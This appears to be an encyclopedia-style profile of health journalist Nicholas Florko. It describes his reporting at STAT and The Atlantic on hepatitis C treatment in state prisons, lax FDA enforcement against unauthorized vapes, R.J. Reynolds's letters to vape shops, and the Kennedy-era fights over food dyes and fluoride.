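# Nicholas Florko's health journalism at STAT and The Atlantic

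## Career and health policy reporting in Washington

Nicholas Florko is an American journalist who covers health policy and the businesses that affect people's health. He started at a trade publication on drug regulation, spent six years at the health news site STAT and two at The Atlantic, and returned to STAT in 2026. He has written about hepatitis C in state prisons, smoking and vaping, and the movement around Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary.

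### Career

Florko studied international studies and biology at American University. Before joining STAT, he was managing editor of FDA Week, part of the trade publisher Inside Health Policy. FDA Week covered only the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, medical devices, tobacco products and most food in the United States, and its readers' jobs could depend on the agency's decisions. According to Talking Biz News, which follows business journalists' careers, he wrote most often about litigation, drug pricing, generic drugs, compounding (pharmacies mixing their own medicines) and off-label promotion (marketing a drug for uses the FDA has not approved).

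Florko joined STAT as a Washington correspondent in September 2018 and wrote its weekly politics newsletter, D.C. Diagnosis, according to his Milken Institute speaker biography. STAT is a digital publication on health, medicine and the life sciences, founded in 2015 and affiliated with Boston Globe Media. Its readers are largely scientists, doctors, investors, drug company staff and regulators. In his last role there, Florko became STAT's first reporter on the "commercial determinants of health", the ways companies make people healthier or sicker.

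*Florko departs STAT News for The Atlantic* (Roush, 2024) reported that The Atlantic had hired Florko as a staff writer in September 2024. The general-interest magazine depends on subscribers, most of whom do not follow health policy for a living. That November it opened a health section, Being Human. *The Atlantic's Sarah Zhang on covering the science and emotion* (Dhanesha, 2024) reported that the wider expansion had brought in three new staff writers and two contributing writers, but did not name them. Florko was very probably one of the three, though no source confirms it, since the magazine hired him about ten weeks earlier and *The Atlantic hires Bloomberg's Brown* (Roush, 2024) announced another health reporter's appointment as staff writer on the same day.

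STAT gave Florko's old beat to an editor, Sarah Todd, in January 2025. In August 2026 it rehired him to cover another new beat, declining trust in science (Roush, 2026, *STAT hires two new reporters*).

Nancy Scola's profile of Florko, Columbia Journalism Review's *Ideological fluoride* (2026), describes his reporting at the September 2026 annual conference of Children's Health Defense, the group Kennedy founded, which blames toxic exposures for chronic disease in children. Most reporters there concentrated on Kennedy's speech, but Florko walked the halls introducing himself because he wanted to know why people distrust medical advice. He told Scola that vaccines work and save lives. He also argued that journalists have spent a decade avoiding people who say vaccines harmed them, for fear of spreading false claims, and that the beliefs have spread anyway. He concluded only that "we probably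 have to try something else." The beliefs might have spread faster with more coverage, so their spread is weaker evidence against avoiding these people than it seems.

### Who decides what in federal health policy

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which Kennedy leads, includes the FDA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the agencies that run public health insurance and fund medical research.

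The FDA decides whether a company may sell a medicine and how much evidence the company must provide. In December 2025, then-commissioner Marty Makary told STAT that the agency would ask for one study of a medical product before considering approval, instead of the standard two, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Is Reshuffling Leadership Roles As Angst Deepens With Pazdur Exit*. A change like that can save a company years. The FDA does not control the price of an approved drug, which the manufacturer sets and insurers, governments and prisons negotiate.

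The CDC tracks disease and advises doctors, states and the public. It has little power to make a state follow the advice.

Congress writes the laws that give the agencies their powers, and it sets their budgets. In 2022, it gave the Medicare insurance programme the power to negotiate some drug prices. The Senate also votes on who runs the agencies. In August 2026, President Trump picked the White House aide Heidi Overton to succeed Makary as FDA commissioner. Eglovitch (2026) noted in *Trump taps Heidi Overton as next FDA Commissioner* that the choice still needed the Senate's consent.

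Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) is the slogan and political movement associated with Kennedy. Kennedy also leads the MAHA Commission, a government body, but the movement itself has no legal powers. To change what Americans eat or which medicines they take, its supporters need an agency, Congress, or a state to act, or a company to change its products voluntarily.

### Reporting on medicines and prisons

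Florko's best-known work on the FDA was collaborative. In 2022, NIHCM, a health care research foundation, gave an award to Adam Feuerstein, Damian Garde, Matthew Herper and Florko for five STAT articles, published between June and December 2021, on "the most contentious drug approval in decades". The drug was almost certainly Biogen's Alzheimer's treatment, which the FDA approved that June. Florko did not share the better-known prize for STAT's reporting on Biogen. *STAT wins third George W. Polk award* (2025) credits Herper, Feuerstein and Garde alone with revealing that the company had used a back channel at the FDA to win approval.

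The prison investigation was Florko's own and concerned hepatitis C, a virus that spreads through blood, most commonly when people share needles. Over many years it can scar the liver until it fails or becomes cancerous. The first drugs to attack the virus directly went on sale in 2013. Current versions, taken as daily pills for eight to 12 weeks, cure more than 95% of patients, according to Smith (2026) in *Why do we still let hepatitis C kill thousands every year?*. The infection is far more common in prison than outside, and prisoners cannot go to another doctor if the prison refuses to treat them.

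The project seems to have begun as a more hopeful story. In 2020 Florko won a fellowship from the Association of Health Care Journalists, and the Commonwealth Fund's *Nicholas Florko* describes the plan: to study three states' strategies for eliminating hepatitis C in their prisons. The series that STAT published on 15 December 2022, under the title "Death Sentence", is mostly about states that were failing. KFF Health News' *Special Report* (2022) lists eight articles, all with Florko's byline. (Roush's 2024 notice calls it a three-part investigation, perhaps counting only the articles that STAT entered for a prize.)

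Over two years Florko spoke to nearly 100 people, filed more than 200 public records requests and read thousands of pages of legal filings, according to STAT's *America's prisons refuse to treat hundreds of patients dying of hepatitis C* (2022). His main finding was that more than 1,000 people in prison died of complications related to hepatitis C in the six years after the cure went on sale, or roughly 170 a year.

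Journalists already knew that prisons were withholding the drugs. For KFF Health News' *State Prisons Fail To Offer Cure To 144,000 Inmates*, reporters had asked every state how many prisoners had the virus and how many were getting treatment. STAT added the number of deaths, which was much harder to get. Federal law requires the Justice Department to collect the cause of each death in custody, but Congress's auditors found that 70% of the records it received lacked at least one required item (Michigan Public, 2023). One of Florko's eight articles is about this problem alone, and describes prison systems resisting STAT's requests throughout.

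Because the records are so poor, the true number of deaths linked to the virus may well be higher than STAT's count. The count also doesn't show how many of those people the pills would have saved, because some officials acknowledged only that hepatitis C "played a role" in a death, and some patients' livers may already have been beyond repair when the drugs arrived.

The lead article is about John Ritchie, who was serving 20 years for armed robbery in Missouri. Ritchie knew he had hepatitis C and knew about the pills to treat it, but the state's corrections department refused to give them to him. Before he died, the MacArthur Justice Center's *Sick enough for saving?* had described his attempts to get treatment. At the time, Missouri held more than 4,500 prisoners diagnosed with hepatitis C and was, in effect, telling them to wait until they were sicker.

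Another article picks out the eight states that STAT judged to be doing worst. Louisville Public Media republished it as *Kentucky is one of 8 states doing the worst job* (2022). For six of the eight, the figures allow a rough comparison of how many prisoners had the virus and how many got the drugs:

| State | Prisoners with hepatitis C | Treated | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | 382 | 7 in 2021 | 2% |
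| Nebraska | 286 | 9 in 2021 | 3% |
| Kentucky | at least 1,841 | just over 100 in 2021 | 5% |
| Texas | 11,301 to 15,563 | 970 in fiscal year 2020 | 6% to 9% |
| Arizona | upward of 8,000 | about 50 a month | 7% to 8% a year |
| Oklahoma | 2,119 | 589 in 2021 | 28% |

The other two are Illinois, where six prisons treated nobody in 2021, and Florida, where hepatitis C was a cause of at least 130 prisoner deaths between 2014 and 2019.

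The list works better as a set of case studies than as a ranking, and STAT acknowledged that it did not rank states on any single measure. It chose some states because officials discouraged treatment or defied lawsuits, and others because many prisoners had died. Oklahoma is therefore on the list with a treatment rate of 28%, while Iowa, which treated less than 4%, is not. The article also describes Oklahoma's death toll of more than 84 as the third-largest of any state, although its figures for Florida, Texas and Arizona are all higher. Differences in the years covered may explain some of this discrepancy.

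The most striking example was Nebraska, where prisoners had to sign a consent form before treatment. Florko obtained the form through a records request. It described "a diversity of medical opinion" about how to manage the infection and warned that the drugs might not help, but did not mention that they cure almost everyone. Raymond Chung, a liver specialist at Massachusetts General Hospital, told STAT there was no such debate. The medical ethicist Arthur Caplan called the form "utterly deceptive". A prison spokeswoman denied that the state discouraged treatment and said officials were reviewing the form.

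In South Dakota, a written policy barred prisoners from being considered for treatment unless they had severe liver scarring or another serious risk factor, such as HIV. A recent tattoo or a single refused medical appointment could then make them ineligible for a year. The state's public health department ran this system until October 2022.

Most prisons gave cost as their reason, which one article in the series addresses. This was a serious objection when the treatment cost $84,000, since curing Oklahoma's 2,119 infected prisoners would have cost about $178 million. Oklahoma's corrections department asked for nearly $100 million to expand treatment, and legislators gave it a fraction of that. But the price had fallen steeply by 2022, and Florko found several states that had worked out how to treat prisoners widely. Cost also can't explain Nebraska's consent form, which the state could have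 corrected for almost nothing.

Where treatment expanded, prisoners had often forced the change in court. Phil Turney, held in Idaho, wrote a lawsuit using a typewriter and a self-help litigation manual, and the state eventually had to treat everyone in its custody. Texas settled a prisoners' lawsuit by agreeing to treat at least 1,200 people a year. But going to court did not always work. Kentucky won a case brought on behalf of more than 1,200 infected prisoners after a federal judge accepted a modest revision of its treatment rules as sufficient. In June 2022, a judge held Arizona in contempt for failing to make the overhaul of prison health care it had agreed to in 2014.

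The series was a finalist in the 2022 Investigative Reporters and Editors awards (IRE, 2022). It also made Florko a finalist for a 2023 Livingston Award, which honours journalists under 35. Caitlin Dickerson of The Atlantic won the national Livingston prize.

The series' effect on policy is harder to establish. Nebraska and South Dakota told STAT that they were revising their documents, and Texas said in a statement after publication that it had treated 3,000 of the 8,000 prisoners it knew to be infected. But Texas was already bound by its settlement, and South Dakota had moved prison health care to another department two months before the series ran. Advocates did take up the findings, and NVHR's *State prisons fail to provide hepatitis C treatment* records that Florko discussed them on a campaigners' call in January 2023.

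Two months before the prison series, Florko was already writing about what became his next beat, the effect of business on public health. *The U.S. is terrible at keeping businesses from worsening public health* (Florko, 2022) reported that American universities and HHS had embraced the study of how people's surroundings affect their health, while the study of how companies affect it got very little attention. His methods changed once he had the beat. When STAT (2024) invited him onto its podcast to explain the job, his latest stories were about cannabis, vapes and raw milk, and much of the reporting consisted of driving to convenience stores and buying the products, though he bought the raw milk on the black market.

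## Reporting on tobacco and vaping at STAT

Most of the vape products in American convenience stores were illegal when Florko was buying them. A vape, or e-cigarette, heats a liquid containing nicotine into an aerosol that the user inhales. *Combating Illicit Substances* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, cites a CDC estimate that more than 6,000 vape products were on sale in the United States in June 2024. The FDA had authorized 41 by April 2026, according to a letter from the family physicians' association AAFP (2026). Much of Florko's tobacco reporting at STAT is about how companies kept selling unauthorized vapes and how the big cigarette makers responded.

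### Premarket authorization

A company needs the FDA's permission, called premarket authorization, before it can legally sell a new tobacco product in the United States. According to the FDA, a product is "new" if it was not on the US market on 15 February 2007 or has been modified since. That includes nearly every vape. Cigarettes that have been sold unchanged since before that date don't need authorization, although they are far more dangerous than vapes.

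The company submits an application covering the product's ingredients, design, manufacture, labels and health risks, according to Keep It Sacred's *FDA Denies Marketing of Two Vuse Menthol E-Cigarette Products*. The FDA then decides whether selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of public health". In practice, the company must show that its vape benefits smokers overall without appealing much to children, according to Fortune's *FDA OKs first menthol e-cigarettes* (2024). A vape that is much safer than a cigarette can still be rejected if the agency expects too many teenagers to start using it.

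The FDA has held vapes in other flavours to a higher standard than tobacco-flavoured ones, reasoning that tobacco-flavoured vapes appeal less to young people. A company that wanted to sell another flavour needed "robust evidence" that it would probably get more smokers to switch completely, or to cut down significantly, than tobacco flavour would.

The law gives the FDA 180 days to review an application, but a late decision does not make the product legal. Companies sought authorization for nearly 6.7 million products by a court-ordered deadline of September 2020. By January 2023, the agency had ruled on more than 99% of them and authorized 23, all tobacco-flavoured.

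Vapes often stayed on sale after the FDA rejected them. Juul, Logic and R.J. Reynolds went to court and kept selling rejected vapes after judges put the FDA's orders on hold, according to KFF Health News. Other companies changed their products. After the FDA barred dozens of vapes made by the Chinese manufacturer Fume from entering the country in July 2022, Fume brought out new ones. Its US sales reached $42 million in the third quarter of 2023, and about 98% of that came from products that were not on the import blacklist, Fortune (2023) reported. PBS's *Thousands of unauthorized vapes are pouring into the U.S. despite FDA crackdown* reported that anyone could start a brand by sending a logo and a list of flavours to a Chinese factory, which would promise tens of thousands of devices within weeks.

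The FDA can seek fines, seizures and court injunctions against illegal sellers, but the law leaves it to the agency whether to do so.

### Companies that ignored the FDA

In August 2022 Florko and Elissa Welle published an investigation into how rarely the FDA used those powers, which STAT's *Morning Rounds* (2022) introduced under the headline "The FDA stands by as vaping industry flouts its orders". They examined warning letters to companies that had apparently kept selling after being refused authorization. By then the FDA had ordered more than 100 manufacturers to stop making over 250 flavours and vapes. Scores of companies were defying the agency, according to the summary in The Rural Blog's *FDA isn't using its power to stop the sale* (2022).

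The agency's own data showed that it had never fined any of these companies or pulled their products off shelves. In several cases it had closed the file on a company it knew was still selling. Florko and Welle said their count was probably too low because it left out the hundreds of companies that had received warning letters but had never applied.

Amanda Wheeler, president of the trade group American Vapor Manufacturers, told STAT that shops were doing their best to work out which products they could still sell, and blamed the FDA for "a complete lack of clarity". That is a reasonable excuse for a shopkeeper who stocks dozens of brands, but a poor one for a manufacturer that the FDA has told to stop making a particular flavour. The FDA declined to make its commissioner, Robert Califf, available for interview, though a spokesperson suggested that tougher enforcement was coming.

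Florko returned to the subject that December, when an outside panel reported on the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products. KFF Health News' *Report Cites Struggles Hindering Fatigued FDA Tobacco Regulators* (2022) lists his story alongside coverage by the Associated Press and The Washington Post. Five former regulators and the Reagan-Udall Foundation, an independent body, found that the center was "reactive and overwhelmed" and that both tobacco companies and health groups kept suing it. They also criticized its failure to clear illegal products from the market, a criticism that STAT (2022) linked to the August investigation. Califf had ordered the review in July, so the investigation didn't prompt it. But the panel's agreement with STAT is good evidence that the reporters hadn't just picked out a few bad cases.

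Enforcement later increased. GAO found that the Justice Department took 88 actions over vapes between the 2022 and 2025 fiscal years, although 50 of them only added a seller to a list of non-compliant delivery businesses. In October 2024, federal agencies also seized 3 million vapes worth an estimated $76 million at retail.

### Reynolds and the vape shops

R.J. Reynolds, one of the largest American cigarette companies, also sells Vuse vapes. On 3 May 2023, Florko reported in STAT that Reynolds, instead of waiting for the government to act, was threatening to sue small vape shops unless they stopped selling flavoured products. STAT (2023) told its newsletter readers that Florko had obtained two of the company's letters.

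Reynolds sent the letters to shops in New Jersey and Alabama and gave them a few days to confirm that they would stop selling flavors. Shops that didn't could face a lawsuit, legal fees and bad publicity. Reynolds also sent a copy of the New Jersey letter to the county prosecutor, apparently to alert the local authorities, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Reynolds Warns Shops to Stop Selling Flavors*.

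According to an unsigned summary of the story, *RJ Reynolds Threatens Legal Action Against Vape Shops Selling Flavored Vapes*, Reynolds argued that the shops were breaking local laws on flavoured tobacco and that selling unauthorized products was unfair competition, which "has harmed and continues to harm" its own vaping business.

Reynolds was open about what it stood to gain. Disposable vapes dominated sales in convenience stores and petrol stations, but the company's Vuse was the most popular single brand there, according to Vaping360's *R.J. Reynolds Asks FDA to Target Disposable Vapes for Enforcement*. If shops stopped stocking rival products, some of the people who bought them would presumably switch to Vuse. In February 2023 a Reynolds affiliate had petitioned the FDA to act against flavoured disposables, and the company was backing a bill in Congress with the same aim. Reynolds said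 the letters showed the importance it placed on keeping illegal products away from underage customers. It told STAT that it had sent similar letters to "retailers across the country", but would not say how many.

Eric Lindblom, a tobacco-control lawyer at Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute, thought the letters could help public health, given how badly the FDA was struggling to police flavoured vapes. But he also found "something distasteful about these kinds of heavy-handed anti-small business tactics" (quoted in O'Neill Institute, 2023). One of the shops sold Elf Bar, a Chinese disposable vape whose main owner had reportedly become a billionaire. The FDA had not yet taken action against Elf Bar, and it was unclear whether Reynolds had threatened any manufacturer, which would be much harder to frighten with legal fees than a small shop.

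Clive Bates, a consultant who promotes vaping as a safer alternative to smoking, objected more strongly. He said Reynolds should not be "hounding vape shops for selling lifesaving products" and should press federal agencies to do their jobs better. Reynolds had already petitioned for a crackdown, which is probably not what Bates meant.

The letters would have helped the health of any teenage customers who gave up nicotine because they could no longer buy Elf Bars at the shops, but harmed that of any adults who went back to cigarettes, which Reynolds also sells.

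Reynolds's own record on flavours made its position awkward. It had asked the Supreme Court to overturn California's ban on flavoured vapes and menthol cigarettes. In 2023 it was selling menthol vapes only because a court had suspended the FDA's order against them, and the FDA later refused six more of its flavoured products, three of them mixed berry. In September 2025 health groups complained to the FDA about the company's plans for Vuse One, a new vape that had no authorization. Reynolds argued that its application had been pending for more than 180 days. The groups replied in *Tobacco Partners Letter on Marketing of Unauthorized New Tobacco Products* (2025) that the delay was irrelevant, and they quoted Reynolds's earlier statements that selling without authorization broke the law, according to Truth Initiative's *Leading Health Groups Urge FDA to Stop Major Tobacco Companies* (2025).

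In 2023, the day before the story about the letters, Florko reported that some tobacco-control groups were opposing a bill to crack down on disposable vapes because they worried that Reynolds was behind it. STAT's newsletter that morning, *New safety concerns over PFAS in food packaging* (2023), carries the story's headline and byline. The groups had wanted illegal vapes off the market for years, so the bill was close to their own policy. They may have opposed it because a law aimed only at disposables would have spared Vuse's devices, which take replaceable cartridges.

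### Menthol cigarettes

Menthol gives cigarettes a minty taste and makes the smoke feel cooler. After California banned menthol cigarettes, Reynolds and ITG Brands began selling new "crisp" cigarettes there. In spring 2023 Florko reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had signalled a crackdown on both companies. STAT (2023) predicted that the dispute would end in a lawsuit that could decide how well state menthol bans work. Reynolds said that its cigarettes complied with the law, according to California Healthline.

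In October 2023, Florko reported that the White House had moved closer to approving the FDA's proposed national ban on menthol cigarettes. He also described the objections that Altria, whose subsidiary makes Marlboro, had filed against an earlier draft. Altria argued that the ban would create illegal markets, cost governments billions of dollars in taxes, destroy thousands of jobs and fail in court, according to an excerpt from the story in KFF Health News' *FDA Proposes Banning Menthol In A Sea Change Anti-Cigarette Effort* (2023).

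Altria had an obvious interest in saying so, but the warning about illegal markets deserved to be taken seriously, given what Florko had found about the FDA's control over vapes. It was never tested, because the Trump administration withdrew the rule days after taking office in 2025. The rule was ready to be issued in final form, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute.

### The dispute over flavours

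The case for vapes rests on the harm of smoking, which kills about 480,000 Americans a year. According to *How the FDA Made a "Gigantic, Chaotic Mess"* in Filter, a magazine sympathetic to vaping, vaping is much less harmful than smoking and helps more people quit than nicotine patches or gum do. Supporters argue that adults who enjoy a flavour are more likely to stay off cigarettes, and that the FDA has asked for nearly impossible proof. R Street Institute's *The Science of Flavored ENDS* cites modelling in which replacing smoking with much safer forms of nicotine would avert between 1.6 million and 6.6 million premature deaths by 2100, depending on the assumptions. The estimate is for replacing cigarettes in general, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit depends on flavours such as mango or mint.

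The case against flavours is mostly about teenagers. American middle and high school students use vapes more than any other tobacco product, according to the Congressional Research Service, and health groups regard sweet flavours as one of the main reasons young people start. The benefit to adults is also uncertain, because many people who take up vaping to quit smoking end up doing both for years, and their health may improve very little.

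Florko took up part of this argument at The Atlantic in a 2025 article, "What's So Bad About Nicotine?", and discussed it on WNYC's *Smoking Kills. But Does Nicotine?*. He explained that smoke causes the cancers that people, including many doctors, blame on nicotine. He said that being safer than cigarettes is "a very low bar", and that nobody he interviewed considered nicotine harmless. The main risk is addiction, and in the article he compares the difficulty of quitting nicotine with that of quitting heroin. He thought people underestimate how demoralizing it is to be unable to stop.

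Florko also shared some of his own opinions on air. He argued that nicotine pouches, small sachets that users tuck under the upper lip, are closer in risk to nicotine gum than to cigarettes. He advised smokers who want to try vaping to choose an FDA-authorized product, citing research from the University of California, Davis, in which some popular disposable vapes released more heavy metals than cigarettes. He carelessly described vape liquid as "essentially water vapor with nicotine", and a caller pointed out that it also contains glycol, glycerin and flavourings.

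His most useful figures for the flavour dispute were about teenagers. Fewer than 8% of high school students vaped regularly in 2024, down from 27% in 2019. Yet PBS reported that the number of vape products on sale nearly tripled between 2020 and 2023, mostly because of flavoured disposables from China. Teenage vaping can evidently fall a long way while illegal flavours are easy to buy, though it might have fallen further without them. Elf Bar, the brand most popular with teenagers, was illegal. Florko worried more about pouches, which students can use unnoticed in class, though he said surveys had not yet shown a spike. Truth Initiative said in September 2025 that pouches were the only tobacco product whose use among young people had grown in recent years.

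### The FDA's decisions in 2026

In May 2026 the FDA authorized its first fruit-flavoured vapes, mango and blueberry pods made by Glas, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). Users must verify their age with government ID, pair the device with a phone and pass periodic biometric checks, as Bloomberg Law's *FDA Tobacco Chief Touts Progress After Clearing Flavored E-Cigs* (2026) reported. Those locks were important to the decision because an FDA memo acknowledged that the fruit flavours were not significantly better than tobacco flavour at helping smokers quit, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Teen temptations beware* (2026) reported that then-commissioner Makary had resisted the authorization before giving way to White House pressure, and that Kennedy's chief spokesperson resigned in protest. The same month, the agency issued guidance that lets companies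 launch certain vapes and nicotine pouches before it has fully reviewed them. Some of the FDA officials who enforce the vaping rules learned of the change only the night before, according to Associated Press' *FDA move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches into U.S. blindsides officials* (2026). In an August letter to Reynolds, published by the Senate Finance Committee, a senator called the new policy "a gift to Big Tobacco" and said it would earn the company far more than the $5 million it might have spent on lunch with the president.

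## Reporting on food and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. at The Atlantic

In two Atlantic articles from the summer of 2025, Florko examined how much Kennedy had changed what Americans eat and drink. In July he argued that the states had done more than the federal government. In August he reported that food companies were promising to give up synthetic dyes but mostly keeping a chemical that makes food white.

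### Pledges, state laws and federal bans

Both arguments depend on who makes a company change its recipe. A company can promise to stop using a synthetic, petroleum-based food dye such as Red 40, but it chooses which products the promise covers and sets its own deadline, and regulators generally can't punish it for breaking the promise. A state law is compulsory but applies only to food sold in that state, although a company may change its recipe everywhere to avoid making two versions. A federal ban covers the whole country, but the FDA has to justify it and companies can challenge it in court.

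Fortune (2025) reported that the FDA banned one dye, Red 3, in January 2025, a month before Kennedy took office. That April, under Kennedy, the agency announced a plan to "phase out" six more by the end of 2026. Kennedy had called the dyes "poisonous compounds", but the plan was only a request to manufacturers, according to the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group that wants stricter rules.

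California had already passed a law against Red 3 in 2023. The maker of Peeps, a marshmallow sweet, was one of the first candy companies to commit to removing the dye. Scott Faber of the Environmental Working Group told Fortune (2026) that this showed "companies can quickly reformulate when they're required to do so".

### What the states did

In *The States Are Going Full RFK Jr* (2025), Florko argued that MAHA's biggest wins were coming from the states, not Washington. His examples included warnings about food additives and action against fluoride in drinking water.

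Fluoride policy is a good example of this argument. Utah and Florida became the first states to ban fluoride in public water, according to Axios' *Fluoride ban efforts show RFK Jr.'s reach* (2026). Kennedy opposes fluoridation, but the CDC can only advise on it. In February 2026, HHS was still waiting for studies before telling Americans how much fluoride is appropriate, and the FDA was considering taking prescription fluoride supplements off the market.

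A MAHA victory doesn't necessarily improve health, though. Water suppliers add fluoride to prevent tooth decay, and the evidence that this harms anyone is weak. Opponents cite a 2024 review by the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, which linked fluoride to lower IQ in children. ProPublica pointed out that the studies came from other countries and involved more than twice the fluoride that US drinking water standards allow. The reviewers wrote that they had not addressed whether fluoride at the recommended American level affects IQ. HHS argues that fluoride works mainly by touching the teeth, so nobody needs to swallow it. That is a reasonable argument for using toothpaste instead, but toothpaste doesn't help children who rarely brush.

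In June 2025 Oklahoma's governor, Kevin Stitt, ordered two state agencies to stop promoting fluoridation and told state leaders to review the use of artificial colours in certain programmes, KGOU (2025) reported, but the order banned neither fluoridation nor the colours. Louisiana's Senate went further. By mid-May it had passed bills to ban fluoridation, restrict ultra-processed food in schools and make the antiparasitic drug ivermectin easier to get, according to Axios' *How MAHA is influencing Louisiana legislation* (2025).

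The number of state bills on Kennedy's themes rose by at least 45% from the previous session, according to E&E News' *Congress is lukewarm on RFK Jr.'s plans*. Many bills fail, so that figure is better evidence of enthusiasm than of results. But the law firm Beveridge & Diamond found in *States Join FDA in the MAHA War on Food Ingredients* that some states had already enacted laws on food chemicals and about 21 others had considered them. That September, the Johns Hopkins Center for a Livable Future largely agreed with Florko, noting that many of the administration's advertised wins relied on states or on companies' promises.

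The federal government was more involved in the states' work than Florko's argument suggests. Oklahoma, for instance, needed a federal waiver before it could stop people from buying soft drinks and candy with food aid. Kennedy also toured Oklahoma and Louisiana to promote their efforts, according to HHS's *Secretary Kennedy Celebrates Bold State Action in Oklahoma, Louisiana*. Congress or the FDA could still undo some of the states' work. The processed food industry is pursuing federal standards that would undercut tougher state rules, according to Raw Story's *'This is killing our children'*.

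### The dye that companies kept

Florko's August article, *The Giant Asterisk to MAHA's Food-Dye Crackdown* (2025), is about the chemical titanium dioxide. (HealSecurity's *The Last Food Dye Standing* is almost certainly a copy of it with a different headline and no byline.) Florko begins with an ice-cream party in Washington, where Kennedy was celebrating a promise by more than 40 ice-cream companies to start phasing out several synthetic dyes. The promise did not cover titanium dioxide.

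Manufacturers use the chemical to whiten salad dressings, soups and low-fat milk. They also use it as a base under bright colours, so it turns up in food that isn't white. A US Department of Agriculture database lists nearly 13,000 brand-name products that contain it, according to CSPI. Shoppers may not notice it because the FDA lets companies list it only as an "artificial color", whereas they must name Red 40 or Yellow 5.

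Florko asked the trade groups why they had left out titanium dioxide. The International Dairy Foods Association said it was "focused on removing certified artificial colors", and the Consumer Brands Association called the numbered dyes "a unique subset". Titanium dioxide comes from a mineral rather than petroleum, but that doesn't make it safer. Kraft Heinz and General Mills, which had promised to drop other dyes, did not respond.

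The evidence that titanium dioxide in food causes harm is weak. The European Union banned it as a food additive in 2022 over concerns that tiny particles could build up in the body and damage DNA. Florko explained that EU officials were acting on "data gaps and uncertainties" and had no clear evidence tying the chemical to particular illnesses. US regulators maintain that it is safe within approved limits, according to Food Safety News' *Skittles quietly drops titanium dioxide as food industry reduces chemicals* (2025).

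Florko argued that the case against the other dyes isn't much stronger. That is roughly right, though researchers have at least tested those dyes on children. Rutgers' *Will banning food dyes improve our health* reports that several dozen human studies have looked at whether food dyes contribute to behaviour problems, and that there is some evidence they do. It also says that the research has plenty of room for improvement and that removing the dyes is unlikely to reduce chronic disease much.

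If companies are willing to give up Red 40 on evidence like this, safety can't be the main reason they are keeping titanium dioxide. Florko writes that they keep it because nothing else whitens food as well. When he bought two blue-cheese dressings to compare, the one with titanium dioxide was pearly white and the one without it looked "a bit like grayish-green mucus". The main substitute, calcium carbonate (chalk), is much less opaque, so a company needs more of it, which can raise costs and change the taste and texture.

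State law had the same gap. California's legislators took titanium dioxide out of their 2023 bill at the last minute, after food companies objected.

Florko credited MAHA with some victories over titanium dioxide. The ice-cream company Turkey Hill was removing it, and PepsiCo was taking it out of Muscle Milk, its only product that contained the chemical. His other example, Skittles, is doubtful because Mars removed titanium dioxide from them at the end of 2024, before Kennedy took office.

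Florko ended by warning that if Kennedy can't get Americans to accept uglier ice cream, he will struggle even more with ingredients that do more than add colour, such as emulsifiers and low-calorie sweeteners. But the assumption that Americans won't accept it comes from the companies, which have hardly tested it, since Skittles, by Florko's own account, look the same as they always did.

### What became of the pledges

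The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that in December 2025 an HHS spokesperson listed "eliminating petroleum-based food dyes from the nation's food supply" among the department's achievements that year. This was at best premature. In a May 2026 tracker of companies' promises, CSPI (2026) found that Coca-Cola, which had used synthetic dyes in 22% of its products in 2020, had no plan to remove them. Danone's commitment was unclear and had no timeline. Conagra had met its first deadline, for frozen food, and had promised to remove dyes from school food by the start of the 2026-2027 school year. But it had given itself until the end of 2027 to remove them from all its products, a year longer than the FDA had asked for. None of the three had promised to avoid titanium dioxide, so Florko's point still held nine months after he made it.

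The FDA then made the exception harder for shoppers to see. In February 2026 it announced that companies could label food as having "no artificial colors" as long as it contained no petroleum-based dyes, according to the Washington Examiner's *FDA slammed over new loophole relaxing artificial food dye ban*. Previously, companies could use that label only if they added no artificial colors at all. The new policy covers food containing titanium dioxide, according to *Experts say new labeling could deceive consumers as dangerous substances still allowed*. In principle, companies could now print "no artificial colors" on the front of a package and list "artificial color" in the ingredients.

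Still, the voluntary approach got further than many people expected. Writing in The Spectator in April, Jane Stannus (2026) called it "fairly successful" and noted that Target was about to stop selling cereals with petroleum-based dyes. A decision like Target's may matter more than a pledge, since a cereal maker that keeps using the dyes loses shelf space across the country. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Tyson and Kraft Heinz had also promised to remove high-fructose corn syrup, another ingredient Kennedy opposes.

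It is hard to know how much of this was Kennedy's doing, because companies were also facing state laws. The White House adviser Calley Means did warn that the administration might regulate companies that broke their promises on dyes, according to KFF Health News' *White House Warns Of Repercussions For Using Artificial Food Dyes*. But Means resigned in October 2026, as Etzel (2026) reported in *MAHA activists jaded by top ally's departure from White House*, and the FDA had shown little interest in making rules. In May, Associated Press' *FDA's new playbook* (2026) described the agency's approach as many media announcements and not much rulemaking. In September, the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2026), in *How is MAHA doing so far?*, described the movement's record as "mostly talk, but not much action" and pointed out that removing dyes was still voluntary.

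### Food and vaccines

In "A MAHA Progress Report", an interview with The Atlantic, Florko said that Kennedy had harmed the vaccination system but had also been surprisingly successful at making deals with food companies.

At his confirmation hearing, Kennedy told senators, "I support the childhood schedule," meaning the CDC's list of recommended vaccines, according to Scientific American's *How a year of RFK, Jr., has changed American science*. In January 2026, the CDC took six shots off that list. Nine former heads of the agency had already accused Kennedy of putting unqualified people on federal health advisory committees and of downplaying vaccines during the largest US measles outbreak in a generation. According to Science-Based Medicine (2026), a site strongly critical of Kennedy, Reuters reported in summer 2026 that he had tried to go much further against vaccines than anyone had suspected.

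*The Two Sides of America's Health Secretary*, published in The Atlantic the same week that the CDC cut its list, drew a similar contrast. The copy in circulation has no byline, so Florko may not have written it. The article covers the new federal dietary guidelines, which advise against ultra-processed food for the first time. Kennedy is enthusiastic about saturated fat, but the guidelines kept the old limit of 10% of daily calories. The writer concluded that Kennedy had been content with small steps on food but had imposed his own beliefs when it came to vaccines, as if the country had "two health secretaries with very different approaches".

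Kennedy's powers probably explain part of the difference. The CDC is part of his department, and it can change its vaccine advice without any company's cooperation. But the agriculture secretary sets the rules for school lunches, and banning an additive requires a case that can survive in court.

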